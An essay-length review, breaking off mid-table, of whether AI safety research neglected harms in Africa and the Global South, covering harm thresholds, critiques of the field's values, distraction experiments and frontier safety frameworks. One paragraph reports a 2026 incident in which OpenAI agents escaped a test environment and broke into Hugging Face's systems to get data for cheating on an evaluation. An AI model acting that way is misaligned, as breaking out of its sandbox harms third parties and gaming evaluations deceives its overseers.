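The evidence for these dangers is stronger on conflict than on manipulation. Abungu and colleagues answer the objection that poor countries won't be able to build advanced weapons by noting that they don't have to. Foreign governments have reportedly supplied drones to the warring factions in Sudan, and armed groups can adapt or smuggle commercial equipment. The case on manipulation rests on surveys of trust, an adult literacy rate of 66 percent in sub-Saharan Africa against 89 percent worldwide, and research linking education to resistance to misinformation. None of this measures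 how easily a chatbot can manipulate people, in Africa or elsewhere.

Most of the list also concerns what AI could do to people in the Global South. That gives their governments good reason to care, but it doesn't show that events there could endanger everyone else. A factory town in Bangladesh could lose its livelihood without affecting humanity's survival. A misaligned system could kill everyone in Nairobi, but the disaster would probably begin in a laboratory elsewhere. Conflict is a better candidate for a danger that starts in the Global South and spreads, since a contagious weapon used in a local war could easily cross the border. Authoritarian rule is another candidate, though it spreads less easily than a virus.

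Abungu and colleagues concede that domestic measures may be of limited use, because people can get around a national block with a virtual private network and the computers running the model may be in another country. They therefore recommend that Global South governments appoint expert groups on highly capable AI, write its risks into national policy, and form coalitions to press AI companies and Western governments. This fits the defenders' view that intervention is most effective where companies build the models. But those companies, and the researchers who advise them, would then have to know what to look for in places they rarely study.

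### A stricter test

Ireri, Abungu and colleagues share Orembo's worry that a model can pass safety tests designed mainly in Western settings and still do harm elsewhere. They propose criteria for deciding which African risks deserve testing first, and these criteria are much narrower than the list in the CIGI paper.

The harm has to be critical, meaning it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes losses equal to 5 percent of a country's GDP. The figure for deaths was calibrated against atrocities and political crises in Africa. Attackers killed hundreds of civilians in about 24 hours in Axum, Ethiopia, in 2020, and the crisis that followed Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election killed at least 3,000 people over five months. The definition also includes hundreds of deaths or grave injuries within weeks, on the reasoning that concentration matters as well as scale. Burundi's political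 crisis of 2015, which killed an estimated 700 to 1,000 people within a year, would probably not qualify.

The harm must also pass a "but for" test, adapted from liability law. A risk qualifies only if the harm would not have reached the threshold without frontier AI. This keeps evaluators from blaming AI for a disaster merely because someone involved used a chatbot, but oddly, it can också exclude harms in which AI causes more deaths than in those it counts. A massacre that would have killed 800 people over several months passes the test if it kills 3,000 because AI-written incitement spreads faster than officials can respond. A war that would have killed 5,000 people anyway, and kills 20,000 because of AI targeting, seems to fail, although AI causes 15,000 deaths in the war and 2,200 in the massacre.

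Finally, the harm has to be sudden. Ireri and colleagues would count a thousand deaths spread over a decade as a societal impact of AI, not a severe risk, because they assume that slow harm is easier to manage and recover from. But in Kasirzadeh's argument, slow harms are the ones that weaken a society's ability to recover. Her final blackout might qualify as sudden, but the years of damage that made it so destructive would not. So people who say that the field overlooks routes to catastrophe disagree about which ones.

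### Malaria and the missing electricity

The best illustration of the argument is the World Health Organization's campaign to eradicate malaria, launched in 1955, which relied on sustained spraying and used much the same strategy everywhere. It succeeded in many regions and failed in others, including Africa. The hazard was the same, but many African countries had weak health systems and large exposed populations, and eradication took money that clinics also needed to treat the sick. Ireri and colleagues think a programme to control the disease rather than eradicate it might have worked better in some of these places. In 2021 malaria was the fourth leading cause of death in Africa but not among the top five on any other continent.

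The comparison with malaria is useful but imperfect, because a developer can change a model before releasing it and nobody could redesign the parasite at its source. If a safeguard works equally well everywhere, the developer doesn't need a separate strategy for each country. The comparison is relevant when a safeguard depends on something outside the model, such as a doctor who notices bad advice or an official who can switch a system off.

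Those conditions are often missing. Fewer than half of Africans have a power supply that works all or most of the time, and only 40 percent of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. Sub-Saharan Africa has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, about a third of the 4.45 that the World Health Organization considers necessary for universal health coverage. Africa has more than 160 public health emergencies a year but produces only around 1 percent of the world's health data, so a model's training data may include little about the diseases there.

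In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced a $50 million plan to put AI tools in 1,000 primary healthcare clinics in Rwanda and other African countries. The tools could do a great deal of good in clinics without enough staff, but the shortage also makes errors harder to catch. A small clinic may have no second doctor to question a wrong dose, and a model that serves hundreds of clinics could repeat the mistake in all of them. Failures can also spread between systems, because a clinic depends on the power grid and the grid depends on communications.

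These figures are good evidence of vulnerability and, with the clinics plan, of growing exposure. They don't show that an AI system has killed thousands of people in this way, or how likely that is. The scenario also concerns a disaster in one region. Ireri and colleagues suggest only that Africa's conditions may expose failures that could happen anywhere, not that Africa has its own kind of AI misalignment.

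### How much harm counts

Thresholds influence which harms developers and regulators look for. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI set this threshold high so that the most severe risks would get attention in proportion to their size. It uses a lower threshold in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the law.

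Ireri and colleagues compared their own threshold with an earlier Anthropic policy whose numbers resembled OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) no longer gives a number and refers to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act applied to harm to 100 or more people or damage of at least $1 billion. An amendment signed in March 2026 lowered the number of people to more than 50, which matches California's SB 53. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

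| Standard | Deaths or serious injuries | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ireri and colleagues | Thousands, or hundreds within weeks | 5% of a country's GDP |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| Anthropic, current policy | No number | No number |
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
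| New York, RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |

A disaster in Africa might fall outside both state laws because of its cause, but not merely because too few people died, since both laws set a lower death threshold than Ireri and colleagues propose. Cooley explains that New York's definition covers particular kinds of model conduct, such as those related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and to autonomous behaviour. Bad medical advice in a thousand clinics might fit none of these categories, however many victims there were.

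The thresholds for economic loss differ more. Ireri and colleagues ask what a $200 billion disaster would do to Kenya and to Britain. The loss would equal roughly 150 percent of Kenya's annual GDP of about $130 billion, but only about 6 percent of Britain's, which is about $3.6 trillion. Kenya has only $10 billion in foreign reserves, while Britain could spend its $175 billion of reserves and would then have to borrow only $25 billion. The accounting is rough, since governments don't simply pay for disasters out of foreign reserves, but a more careful calculation would hardly change the contrast.

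OpenAI's $200 billion figure is almost meaningless for a very small economy. São Tomé and Príncipe, with a GDP of about $822 million, would need more than 240 years to produce that much. Under the 5 percent rule, its threshold would be about $40 million. Kenya's would be $6.5 billion, and Britain's would be $180 billion, close to OpenAI's figure. The rule sets a higher threshold than the state laws' $1 billion only for countries with a GDP above $20 billion.

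### National and global catastrophe

Someone who puts extinction first will reply that a relative threshold replaces global catastrophe with national catastrophe. Ireri and colleagues call a $200 billion loss an existential crisis for Kenya, by which they mean the possible collapse of its currency and decades of dependence on a bailout. That would be dreadful for Kenyans, but humanity would survive it. The definitions of global catastrophe they cite are far more demanding, with one requiring 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses. A researcher with a limited budget can't treat a $40 million loss in São Tomé as equal to a British loss more than 4,000 times as large.

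This is correct as an argument about priorities. It makes sense to measure money in relative terms and deaths in absolute ones, because a death is equally bad in any country, while losing $1,000 hurts a poor family more than a rich one. But a country's GDP depends on both the number of people and their incomes, and São Tomé's threshold is so low mainly because few people live there. Loss per person, adjusted for income, would be a fairer guide to how much people suffer.

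The reply also applies to OpenAI's threshold, however. Thousands of deaths are a tiny fraction of 10 million, and $200 billion is 2 percent of $10 trillion, so OpenAI already plans for harms well below the level of global catastrophe. It could defend this by treating the threshold as a warning sign, because a model that can help kill thousands of people may be close to one that can help kill millions. That reason is sensible, but it makes a threshold in dollars look badly chosen. A cyberattack that shut down Kenya's power grid might reveal the same dangerous ability as an attack on Britain's but do a small fraction of the damage in dollars, so a dollar threshold could miss the warning.

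Someone who cares only about global disasters still has reason to care about national ones that can spread. Ireri and colleagues point out that where there are few sensors, authorities may not detect a biological release until casualties mount. That delay leads to more deaths nearby if the agent is a toxin, but it gives a contagious pathogen time to reach other countries. The reliability of a clinic's electricity supply then affects the risk to people in London and Tokyo.

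## A third view: the exclusion was deliberate and unjust

Critics who call the exclusion unjust object to the values behind the choice. They think the field put off helping people AI was already harming because it had too narrow a view of whose interests matter.

### Where the values came from

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres made the historical version of this case in 2024. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping ideologies: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes transhumanism as the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves, for instance by extending their lives indefinitely or gaining new senses.

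In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro restate the argument. They say that early eugenicists used intelligence to rank people's worth, that the TESCREAL movements inherited this idea of intelligence, and that AI safety took its leading thinkers and many of its goals from those movements. They conclude that the field's disregard for racism against Black people comes from its intellectual roots and is no accident. Gebru and Torres also try to explain why the same circles both fear superintelligence and build it. In their account, a technology that could create paradise could also destroy humanity, and the fear of destruction makes people want to build it first.

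The paper mainly criticizes the race to build artificial general intelligence. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a web page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as an explanation of what motivates that race. Globaia, in notes on the paper, adds that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and that not everyone associated with them holds all the views. This makes the paper weaker evidence about why a particular safety researcher ignored Ethiopia. She may have come to the field through an engineering problem and never heard of cosmism. Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all.

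In *Effective Altruism*, Gleiberman makes a stronger claim about intent, calling effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". Gleiberman argues that the movement's leaders and funders presented transhumanism as a natural extension of foreign aid and turned transhumanist optimism about technology into a concern with safety. Ord's move from global poverty to existential risk fits this account, but it fits his own explanation equally well, so careers like his can't show which account is right.

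### Whose harm is a catastrophe

Silva and Oduro also have an argument that depends less on who influenced whom. They take it from Sylvia Wynter, a Jamaican theorist who studied how the West came to define the human:

1. Modern Western thought uses one kind of person, the white middle-class man, as its model of a human being. Wynter calls this figure Man and says he is "overrepresented", because he stands in for everyone.
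2. Western thinkers defined Man against Black and Indigenous people, whom they classed as less than human, and used the distinction to justify slavery and colonial rule.
3. People who still think this way will call a harm a catastrophe if it would reach Man, and will give it a lesser name if it would not.
4. AI safety treats engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control as catastrophes, and treats racism as bias.

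Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is called a catastrophe or a bias depends on who suffers it, not on how severe it is. They argue that anti-Black racism is itself catastrophic because it justified reorganising land, labour and capital across the world for the benefit of a small elite.

Developers' safety frameworks give the argument some support. Most have triggers for weapons, hacking and loss of control, but none for a model that systematically disadvantages Black users in housing, employment or criminal justice. Silva and Oduro mention two exceptions. NVIDIA refers unlawful discrimination at scale to an independent ethics committee, and Cohere's framework covers discriminatory outcomes in ordinary use. Silva and Oduro also cite research showing that toxicity filters and alignment training can harm speakers of African American English. The researchers published this work as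 ethics, even though the harm it documented came from safety measures.

Besides severity and race, the field's preference for sudden disasters could explain the exclusion. Suppose a hospital triage model wrongly sends Black patients home, and 2,000 of them die over five years. A terrorist attack planned with a chatbot might kill the same number in a day, and most frameworks would require safeguards only against the attack. The number of deaths can't explain the difference. A defender could again reply that the attack is a warning sign of something larger, while the number of hospitals using the software limits the triage deaths. But most frameworks would probably also omit a slow, scattered harm that fell mainly on wealthy white people, which suggests that the preference for sudden disasters explains much of what Silva and Oduro attribute to race.

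In *Existentially Adverse Outcomes from AI in the Global South*, an essay for the AI Now Institute's lexicon of AI terms, Singh and Vale ask who a risk is existential for. Like the disaster researchers, they assume that the harm a hazard does depends partly on vulnerability and exposure. They add that the Global South is more vulnerable, partly because of colonialism, and that the richer North is creating new hazards there. A United Nations panel reported that autonomous weapons were used against retreating forces in Libya. Chatbots threaten call-centre jobs in the Philippines, and mining for AI hardware and the electronic waste from it do the most damage where regulation is weak. Singh and Vale conclude that people in the South already face dangers "of equivalent magnitude and moral significance" to those that existential risk researchers predict.

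The claim about magnitude is hard to accept. A family that loses its income may be in desperate trouble, but extinction would kill that family and every other one. The word "existential" changes meaning during the argument, from the survival of humanity to the survival of a community or its way of life. The claim about moral significance is easier to defend, since many people think a wrong that one group does to another matters for reasons beyond the number of victims.

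Singh and Vale have a better argument from Bostrom's own categories. One of his types of existential catastrophe is "flawed realisation", in which humanity reaches technological maturity but in a way that is dismal and beyond repair. Singh and Vale propose that this include a future with safe superintelligence, ecological collapse and widespread misery among vulnerable populations. Such a future would qualify if the misery were permanent, but they don't show that it would be. Still, anyone who worries about the lock-in of bad values has to take the proposal seriously.

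They also draw on the researcher K. Kuhlemann's argument that some risks attract interest because they are "sexy", meaning sudden, easy to picture, related to technology and clearly within a particular academic discipline. This could explain why superintelligence gets more attention than electronic waste, even if no one ranked human beings by their worth.

### Who gets to decide

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, object to how extinction came to be ranked first. They argue that people who claim to speak for all humanity should draw on the knowledge and moral traditions of a wide range of it, and that the people who made this ranking did not. They call this requirement epistemic justice, which means fairness in producing knowledge and in deciding whom to believe. Technology executives have a financial interest in AI, and a 2022 magazine article described the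 typical effective altruist as a white man in his twenties with a university degree. A 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics found African and South American countries unrepresented. Jecker and colleagues conclude that the ranking does not have the universal standing its supporters claim.

Wider consultation could change the ranking. Utilitarians count everyone's well-being impartially, however distant the person. Jecker and colleagues describe a reading of ubuntu, an African ethic of solidarity, that permits some partiality towards people alive now, much as people may favour their own families. They also cite work on African philosophy that treats past, present and future generations as a single community. Someone who consulted these traditions might give the distant future less weight but would be unlikely to ignore it.

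Jecker and colleagues also want the risk of extinction from AI to be weighed, alongside nuclear weapons, climate change, drug-resistant infections, and AI's present harms and possible benefits. They assume that the other large threats are at least as likely to become existential, but give no estimates. *Beyond the robot apocalypse*, a shorter piece by Jecker, Atuire and colleagues, calls for "AI justice" as well as AI safety.

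Their point about financial interest needs more support, because companies usually play down the dangers of their products and it isn't obvious why an executive would gain from saying that his might kill everyone. As a possible answer, Domino and Weedon argue that people choose where to locate a risk, and that locating it inside the model makes it the responsibility of the laboratory and the experts who test its systems. The company then has a large say in what counts as safe. Technical safeguards may also do nothing for people AI has already harmed, who have a right to hold someone accountable and obtain a remedy. Domino and Weedon conclude that discussions of AI risk should begin with people's rights and cover everyone involved in making, governing and using the systems.

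One of their examples is the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data for cheating on an evaluation. News reports described a "rogue" agent and "out-of-control AI". Independent investigators treated governance as outside their scope but listed several human decisions that contributed. OpenAI also acknowledged that an internal team had identified an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May. Anyone who wants to prevent another escape needs to know about those decisions, whether or not they care about human rights.

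A rights-based approach rejects the idea that a big enough benefit to others can cancel what a particular person is owed. But it would not automatically put present harms first, because extinction would violate people's right to life.

All these arguments need to show why AI safety should be held to a higher standard than most fields, which leave people out without wronging them. A cancer researcher, for example, does no injustice to malaria patients. The best reason is the field's influence. Silva and Oduro argue that the frameworks of frontier developers determine which evaluations get built, and that evaluations affect which research wins funding and publication. The field had little power of this kind when it was a few hundred people working on an obscure problem, but now that it helps governments decide what "safety" means, it has a stronger obligation to the people its definition omits.

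### What the defenders can answer

When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark, a cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, about dangers such as biometric surveillance, he replied that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter". Extinction would kill the worst-off people along with everyone else, so they too have a stake in preventing it. Price (2024) adds in *Big bang, low bar* that, as a basic principle of risk management, the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Both points are reasons to reject the claim that extinction is a rich person's worry.

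They don't answer the complaint about distribution. Imagine a country of a million people in which an AI disaster threatens everyone with a 1 percent chance of death. A minority of 50,000 faces a further 3 percent chance of death from faulty medical software. Halving the risk of the disaster would save 5,000 lives in expectation, while fixing the software would save 1,500, so a person who wants to save the most lives should work on the disaster. But a member of the minority faces a total risk of about 4 percent. Halving the risk of the disaster would lower her total to about 3.5 percent, while fixing the software would lower it to 1 percent. She has good reason to want the software fixed first, even though the disaster threatens her too.

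Counting future generations would make the case for preventing the disaster much stronger, but it wouldn't change what is best for her. Jecker and colleagues would resist counting them anyway, because they argue that people who never exist are not wronged by not existing. And if the disaster never happens, the faulty software will still have mattered.

Another answer is that an idea's origin does not refute it. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also developed the statistical concept of correlation, and opponents of eugenics use correlation too. Whether an AI system will resist being switched off does not depend on what anyone believed about IQ in 1910. This is a good reply to someone who infers from the history that the danger is imaginary.

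That reply is weaker against someone who objects to the values used in the ranking. Estimates of scale depend on judgements about which losses matter, and a history of ranking human beings is a reason to check those judgements, just as a drug company's funding is a reason to check a trial. One way to check is to remove the suspect assumption and see whether the conclusion still holds. The case for preventing the deaths of people alive today would still hold, since it assumes only that their deaths are bad, but a case that relied on the special value of an enhanced, spacefaring civilization might not.

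Many defenders, 80,000 Hours among them, also accept that present harms are serious, so it is unfair to accuse the whole field of indifference. Torres, whom Farsight quotes, says that longtermism "minimises and trivialises current-day suffering", which may be true of the theory's arithmetic but doesn't describe everyone who uses it. But the complaint was about who gets help, and a woman who has lost her benefits to an automated system gains nothing when a researcher agrees that her case is serious and then works on something else.

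### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics often add that the field's warnings draw attention away from present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, worried that a focus on extinction might keep people from addressing the disruption AI causes today. More recently, Deselaers (2026) wrote in *Forget future existential threats*, published in a South African newspaper in November, that alarm about future AI agents might distract readers from the abuse of women that AI was already automating.

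Experiments can partly answer this question. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 each in the United States and the United Kingdom, and the third had 4,800 in the United States. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate risks or AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

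The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the distraction charge were correct, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. The table shows the effect on those ratings, with P values adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested. By convention, a P value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

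| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

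Only the impact rating in the second experiment moved in the direction that critics would predict. It fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance (P = 0.051), which alone is not a good reason to dismiss it. But the larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop, and the only significant effect in the table is in the opposite direction. Participants in the third experiment also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

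This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction don't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage, and no evidence about what editors, legislators or funders do. All the participants lived in two rich countries, and the published results don't show whether they cared about harm to people elsewhere.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) look at those other channels in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They reconstruct the charge as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they promote self-regulation, helps companies frame the debate around the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The second is that these effects would distract from the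 real harms of today's AI.

They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, including tobacco and energy, usually by minimising risks. Legislators were also working on present harms. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and President Biden's executive order on AI addressed bias, fraud and job displacement.

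Some of this evidence is out of date. California and New York now have laws on catastrophic harm from frontier models, so Newsom's veto is no longer good evidence that politicians resist such proposals. Anyone repeating the argument today would need newer examples, though the new laws don't prove distraction, since a state can pass more than one law about AI. One of the paper's contributors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 open letter. That is an interest worth knowing about by the standard that Jecker and colleagues apply to executives, though it doesn't make the analysis wrong.

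Swoboda and colleagues rely on a 2023 review by Grunewald for what happened after that letter. He found that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, had grown or held steady, and that organisations working on it were still receiving grants. This is evidence against an immediate collapse in attention or funding. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so money awarded in 2023 may reflect decisions made before the warnings became prominent. Continued funding also doesn't show how much these organisations would have received without the warnings.

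Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer worried about bias might clean the training data, while one worried about extinction might think that ineffective and work on something else.

### Concern and working hours

That concession points to a difference between public concern and research resources that both sides often miss. Concern about one risk need not reduce concern about another. A person who reads about rogue AI can also become more worried about biased software, and Hoes and Gilardi found something like this in their first experiment. But researchers have limited time and grants, so work on one problem can leave less for the other, even if some projects address both.

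Who loses from a trade-off depends on where the money or researchers would otherwise have gone. If a donor gives $1 million to research on extinction and would otherwise have given it to a digital rights group, the digital rights group loses. If she would otherwise have bought mosquito nets, people at risk of malaria lose, and AI ethics is unaffected. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan, whom Jecker and colleagues quote, had this second case in mind when she asked why anyone would pay for nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". Similarly, many alignment researchers might otherwise have gone into ordinary software engineering.

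The case for putting extinction first assumes that labour and grants are scarce. Defenders who answer the distraction charge by saying that attention isn't zero-sum are right about public concern, but they can't say the same of labour and grants. The field has no need to leave out either problem unless it must choose between them, and then the people whose problem it leaves out lose something. Critics who ask the field to take on regional harms face the same constraint, because they have to say which existing work should shrink.

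According to Jecker and colleagues, William MacAskill concedes that longtermism favours directing resources away from present concerns such as global poverty and towards preventing existential risk. A defender who concedes this can still argue that the loss is worth it. That argument is much easier to make about AI's present harms if other people are working on them.

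## Does the record show a choice or an oversight?

The field's documents are a better guide than theories about what it was thinking, because they can show the four marks of a deliberate choice: somebody considered the problem, stated a scope that excluded it, gave a reason, and later checked that the reason still held. Founders, funders, companies and the people who write ordinary conference papers have left different kinds of evidence, and a founder's careful decision in 2008 doesn't show that a graduate student made one in 2025.

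### Totalitarianism in the early texts

The founders knew about totalitarianism. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) includes "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter by the economist Bryan Caplan. In his blog post *What the Future Holds*, Caplan recalls that the editors asked him to contribute and that most of the other writers were natural scientists.

Caplan wrote that totalitarian governments killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, but that the main ones did not last long. If they were short-lived only by luck, and future rulers could learn to stay in power indefinitely, he thought totalitarianism would be "one of the most important global catastrophic risks to stop before it starts". He estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He discussed particular countries,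 chiefly the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and Maoist China, but mostly as history.

Caplan also considered surveillance and explained why it worried him less. He wrote that better technology would help a regime find dissidents but "is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer". The later Soviet Union had kept people in fear by jailing only a few thousand a year, and he argued that the real threat to such regimes came from secret doubters inside the party. He thought the main danger was world government, and cut his estimate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent on the assumption that the number of countries does not fall. He mentioned AI only in a footnote. Bostrom had suggested to him that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world, and Caplan replied that no country could keep such a breakthrough to itself for long enough.

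Anyone who accepted all this had a stated reason to set aside AI surveillance within a single country. But Caplan wrote long before language models could read a whole population's messages, and Bostrom later suggested that ubiquitous surveillance might make a regime impossible to overthrow. Whether to set the issue aside was still an open question, and someone needed to revisit it.

Ten years later several people did. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) examined threats to digital, physical and political security. Its 26 contributors included Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI and now head of Anthropic, and Helen Toner of Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving. They explained that authoritarian governments could already gather data on most of their citizens but many could not afford to use it efficiently. AI could pick out the likely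 leaders of an opposition group from its network of contacts and find the few minutes of video a human agent needed to see. They wrote that such concerns "are most significant in the context of authoritarian states" and cited China's plans for a social credit score. However, most of the remedies they described were meant to protect public debate in democracies, and they called restraining authoritarian governments "an even more daunting challenge".

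The same report is unusually clear about its scope. Brundage and colleagues concentrated on intentional harm because unintentional harm, such as algorithmic bias, had received more attention in other work on AI and society. Here they openly applied the argument from neglectedness to a particular problem. They also chose to set aside mass unemployment and the way AI distributes risks and benefits across society. They accepted that these matters were important but gave no reason for excluding them beyond saying that they were out of scope.

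In *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2018) put "robust totalitarianism" first in a list of four sources of catastrophic risk, ahead of war between great powers and misaligned superhuman AI. He thought that lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to leaders. Autonomous weapons worried him partly because dictators have needed the consent of officers and soldiers to carry out repression, and machines would remove that check. He asked researchers to map these trends and propose safeguards. He also knew about nearer problems, and in slides for a talk at the machine-learning conference NIPS he listed fairness in hiring, loans and policing among near-term challenges, and mass surveillance and repression among extreme ones.

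The agenda says little about particular places other than the great powers. One reason Dafoe gave for studying domestic politics was that it could influence "the character of the Chinese and US governments", which would be important players in AI. He expected AI to widen inequality between people and probably between countries, and he noted that countries without AI industries feared missing out on the profits. He also wrote that questions about domestic politics were generally less relevant if artificial general intelligence was coming within ten years. This may have had more influence than he intended, since anyone who came to expect it soon could take the remark as a reason to drop the subject.

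### What followed, and what funders wanted

There is less evidence that AI safety researchers did what Dafoe asked. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a later profile of the problem, recommends both his agenda and an interview with Caplan. But the profile says of one kind of work on the problem, "We're not sure exactly what this kind of work would look like".

*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) examines how AI reduces the cost and labour of mass surveillance, how police use it to predict crime, and how an international market spreads the technology to democracies as well as dictatorships. Dafoe had called for work of this kind, but a paper published eight years later doesn't show that the AI safety field took up his request.

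The evidence about funders is mostly indirect. Dafoe explained in his preface that he concentrated on extreme risks because he was writing for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who gave them priority, including many effective altruists. This shows what he thought donors wanted, but donors might have described their priorities differently. Coefficient Giving, which devised the first version of the framework that 80,000 Hours uses, had a method for making such choices, but that doesn't show that it applied the method to police surveillance in Uganda and recorded the result.

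The founders chose to focus on the most severe harms. They considered totalitarianism, counted it as a catastrophic risk, and explained their interest in extremes. Only the last mark of a choice is missing, because the reasons for neglecting surveillance in ordinary dictatorships dated from 2008 and few people seem to have tested them against newer technology. Funders evidently preferred extreme stakes, but that doesn't explain why research on particular repressive states wouldn't qualify.

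### What the companies agreed to look for

Frontier model developers set out their priorities in frontier safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if it finds them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and four more made the same promise later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025 and lists the threats each one covers. The table shows how many frameworks cover each of the main threats.

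| Threat | Frameworks that cover it, out of 12 |
|---|---:|
| Biological or chemical weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| AI that automates AI research | 6 |
| Loss of control, misalignment or autonomous action | 5 |
| Manipulation or persuasion | 2 |
| Discrimination | 2 |
| Surveillance or political repression | 0 |

The two frameworks that include discrimination come from NVIDIA and Cohere. METR observes that both companies emphasise risks in particular areas of use rather than focusing solely on catastrophe. Their frameworks show that a company can include present harms in this kind of document. But NVIDIA's category is "unlawful discrimination at-scale" and Cohere's is illegal discriminatory outcomes. If a company takes those words literally, someone in a country with weak discrimination law gets less protection than someone in California.

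The zero in the last row calls for some caution because METR's summaries are short, and a company may deal with surveillance in its rules for customers. The manipulation category also covers some political harm, since METR's example is election interference. Still, Caplan and Dafoe had both treated totalitarianism as a catastrophic risk, and by 2025 it was not a separate category among the threats these companies had agreed to test for.

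The frameworks from Naver, which is South Korean, and G42, which is based in Abu Dhabi, differ little from the Californian ones. G42's covers biological threats and cyberattacks, and Naver's covers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons. A shared template probably explains the similarity better than national background does.

Companies are open about choosing to focus on the most severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) defines their frameworks as policies on catastrophic risk, and the evaluation organisations that work with developers state a similar scope. Ireri and colleagues quote one of these organisations, Apollo Research, as describing its mission as addressing "extreme risks from frontier AI systems".

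Evidence that the field chose to leave out certain regions is much harder to find. A focus on severe harm doesn't justify assuming that a test designed in one country will detect harm in another. Ireri and colleagues criticise that assumption as a "portability trap". If a model could help cause thousands of deaths in Kinshasa by a route that doesn't exist in San Francisco, the harm would be within the field's stated scope, but a test designed in San Francisco could still miss it.

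All twelve companies say they will update their policies as they learn more, which might supply the fourth mark. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* finds many of the commitments so vague that outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept them. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would score only 54 percent on the paper's scale, which is triple the median. The companies deliberately chose to concentrate on the most severe harms, but their failure to consider where harms occur looks like an oversight. Their promises to revise the policies give little assurance that anyone will notice it.

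### Six years of conference papers

Agendas and company policies show what leaders intended. To see what researchers published, Silva and Oduro collected the titles and abstracts of papers accepted for the main programmes of ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. They dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, which left 69,290. About 76 percent came from four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), 21 percent from three on language processing (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and 2.5 percent from three on ethics (FAccT, AIES and EAAMO).

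Language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek sorted the papers in two stages. First, one model assigned each paper to safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, choosing safety or ethics in unclear cases. This produced 8,374 candidates. Another model then rated how central safety or ethics was to each candidate and discarded papers that mentioned it only as a side note, leaving 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. It also recorded each paper's topic, methods and evidence, and whether the abstract mentioned harm to people.

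| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
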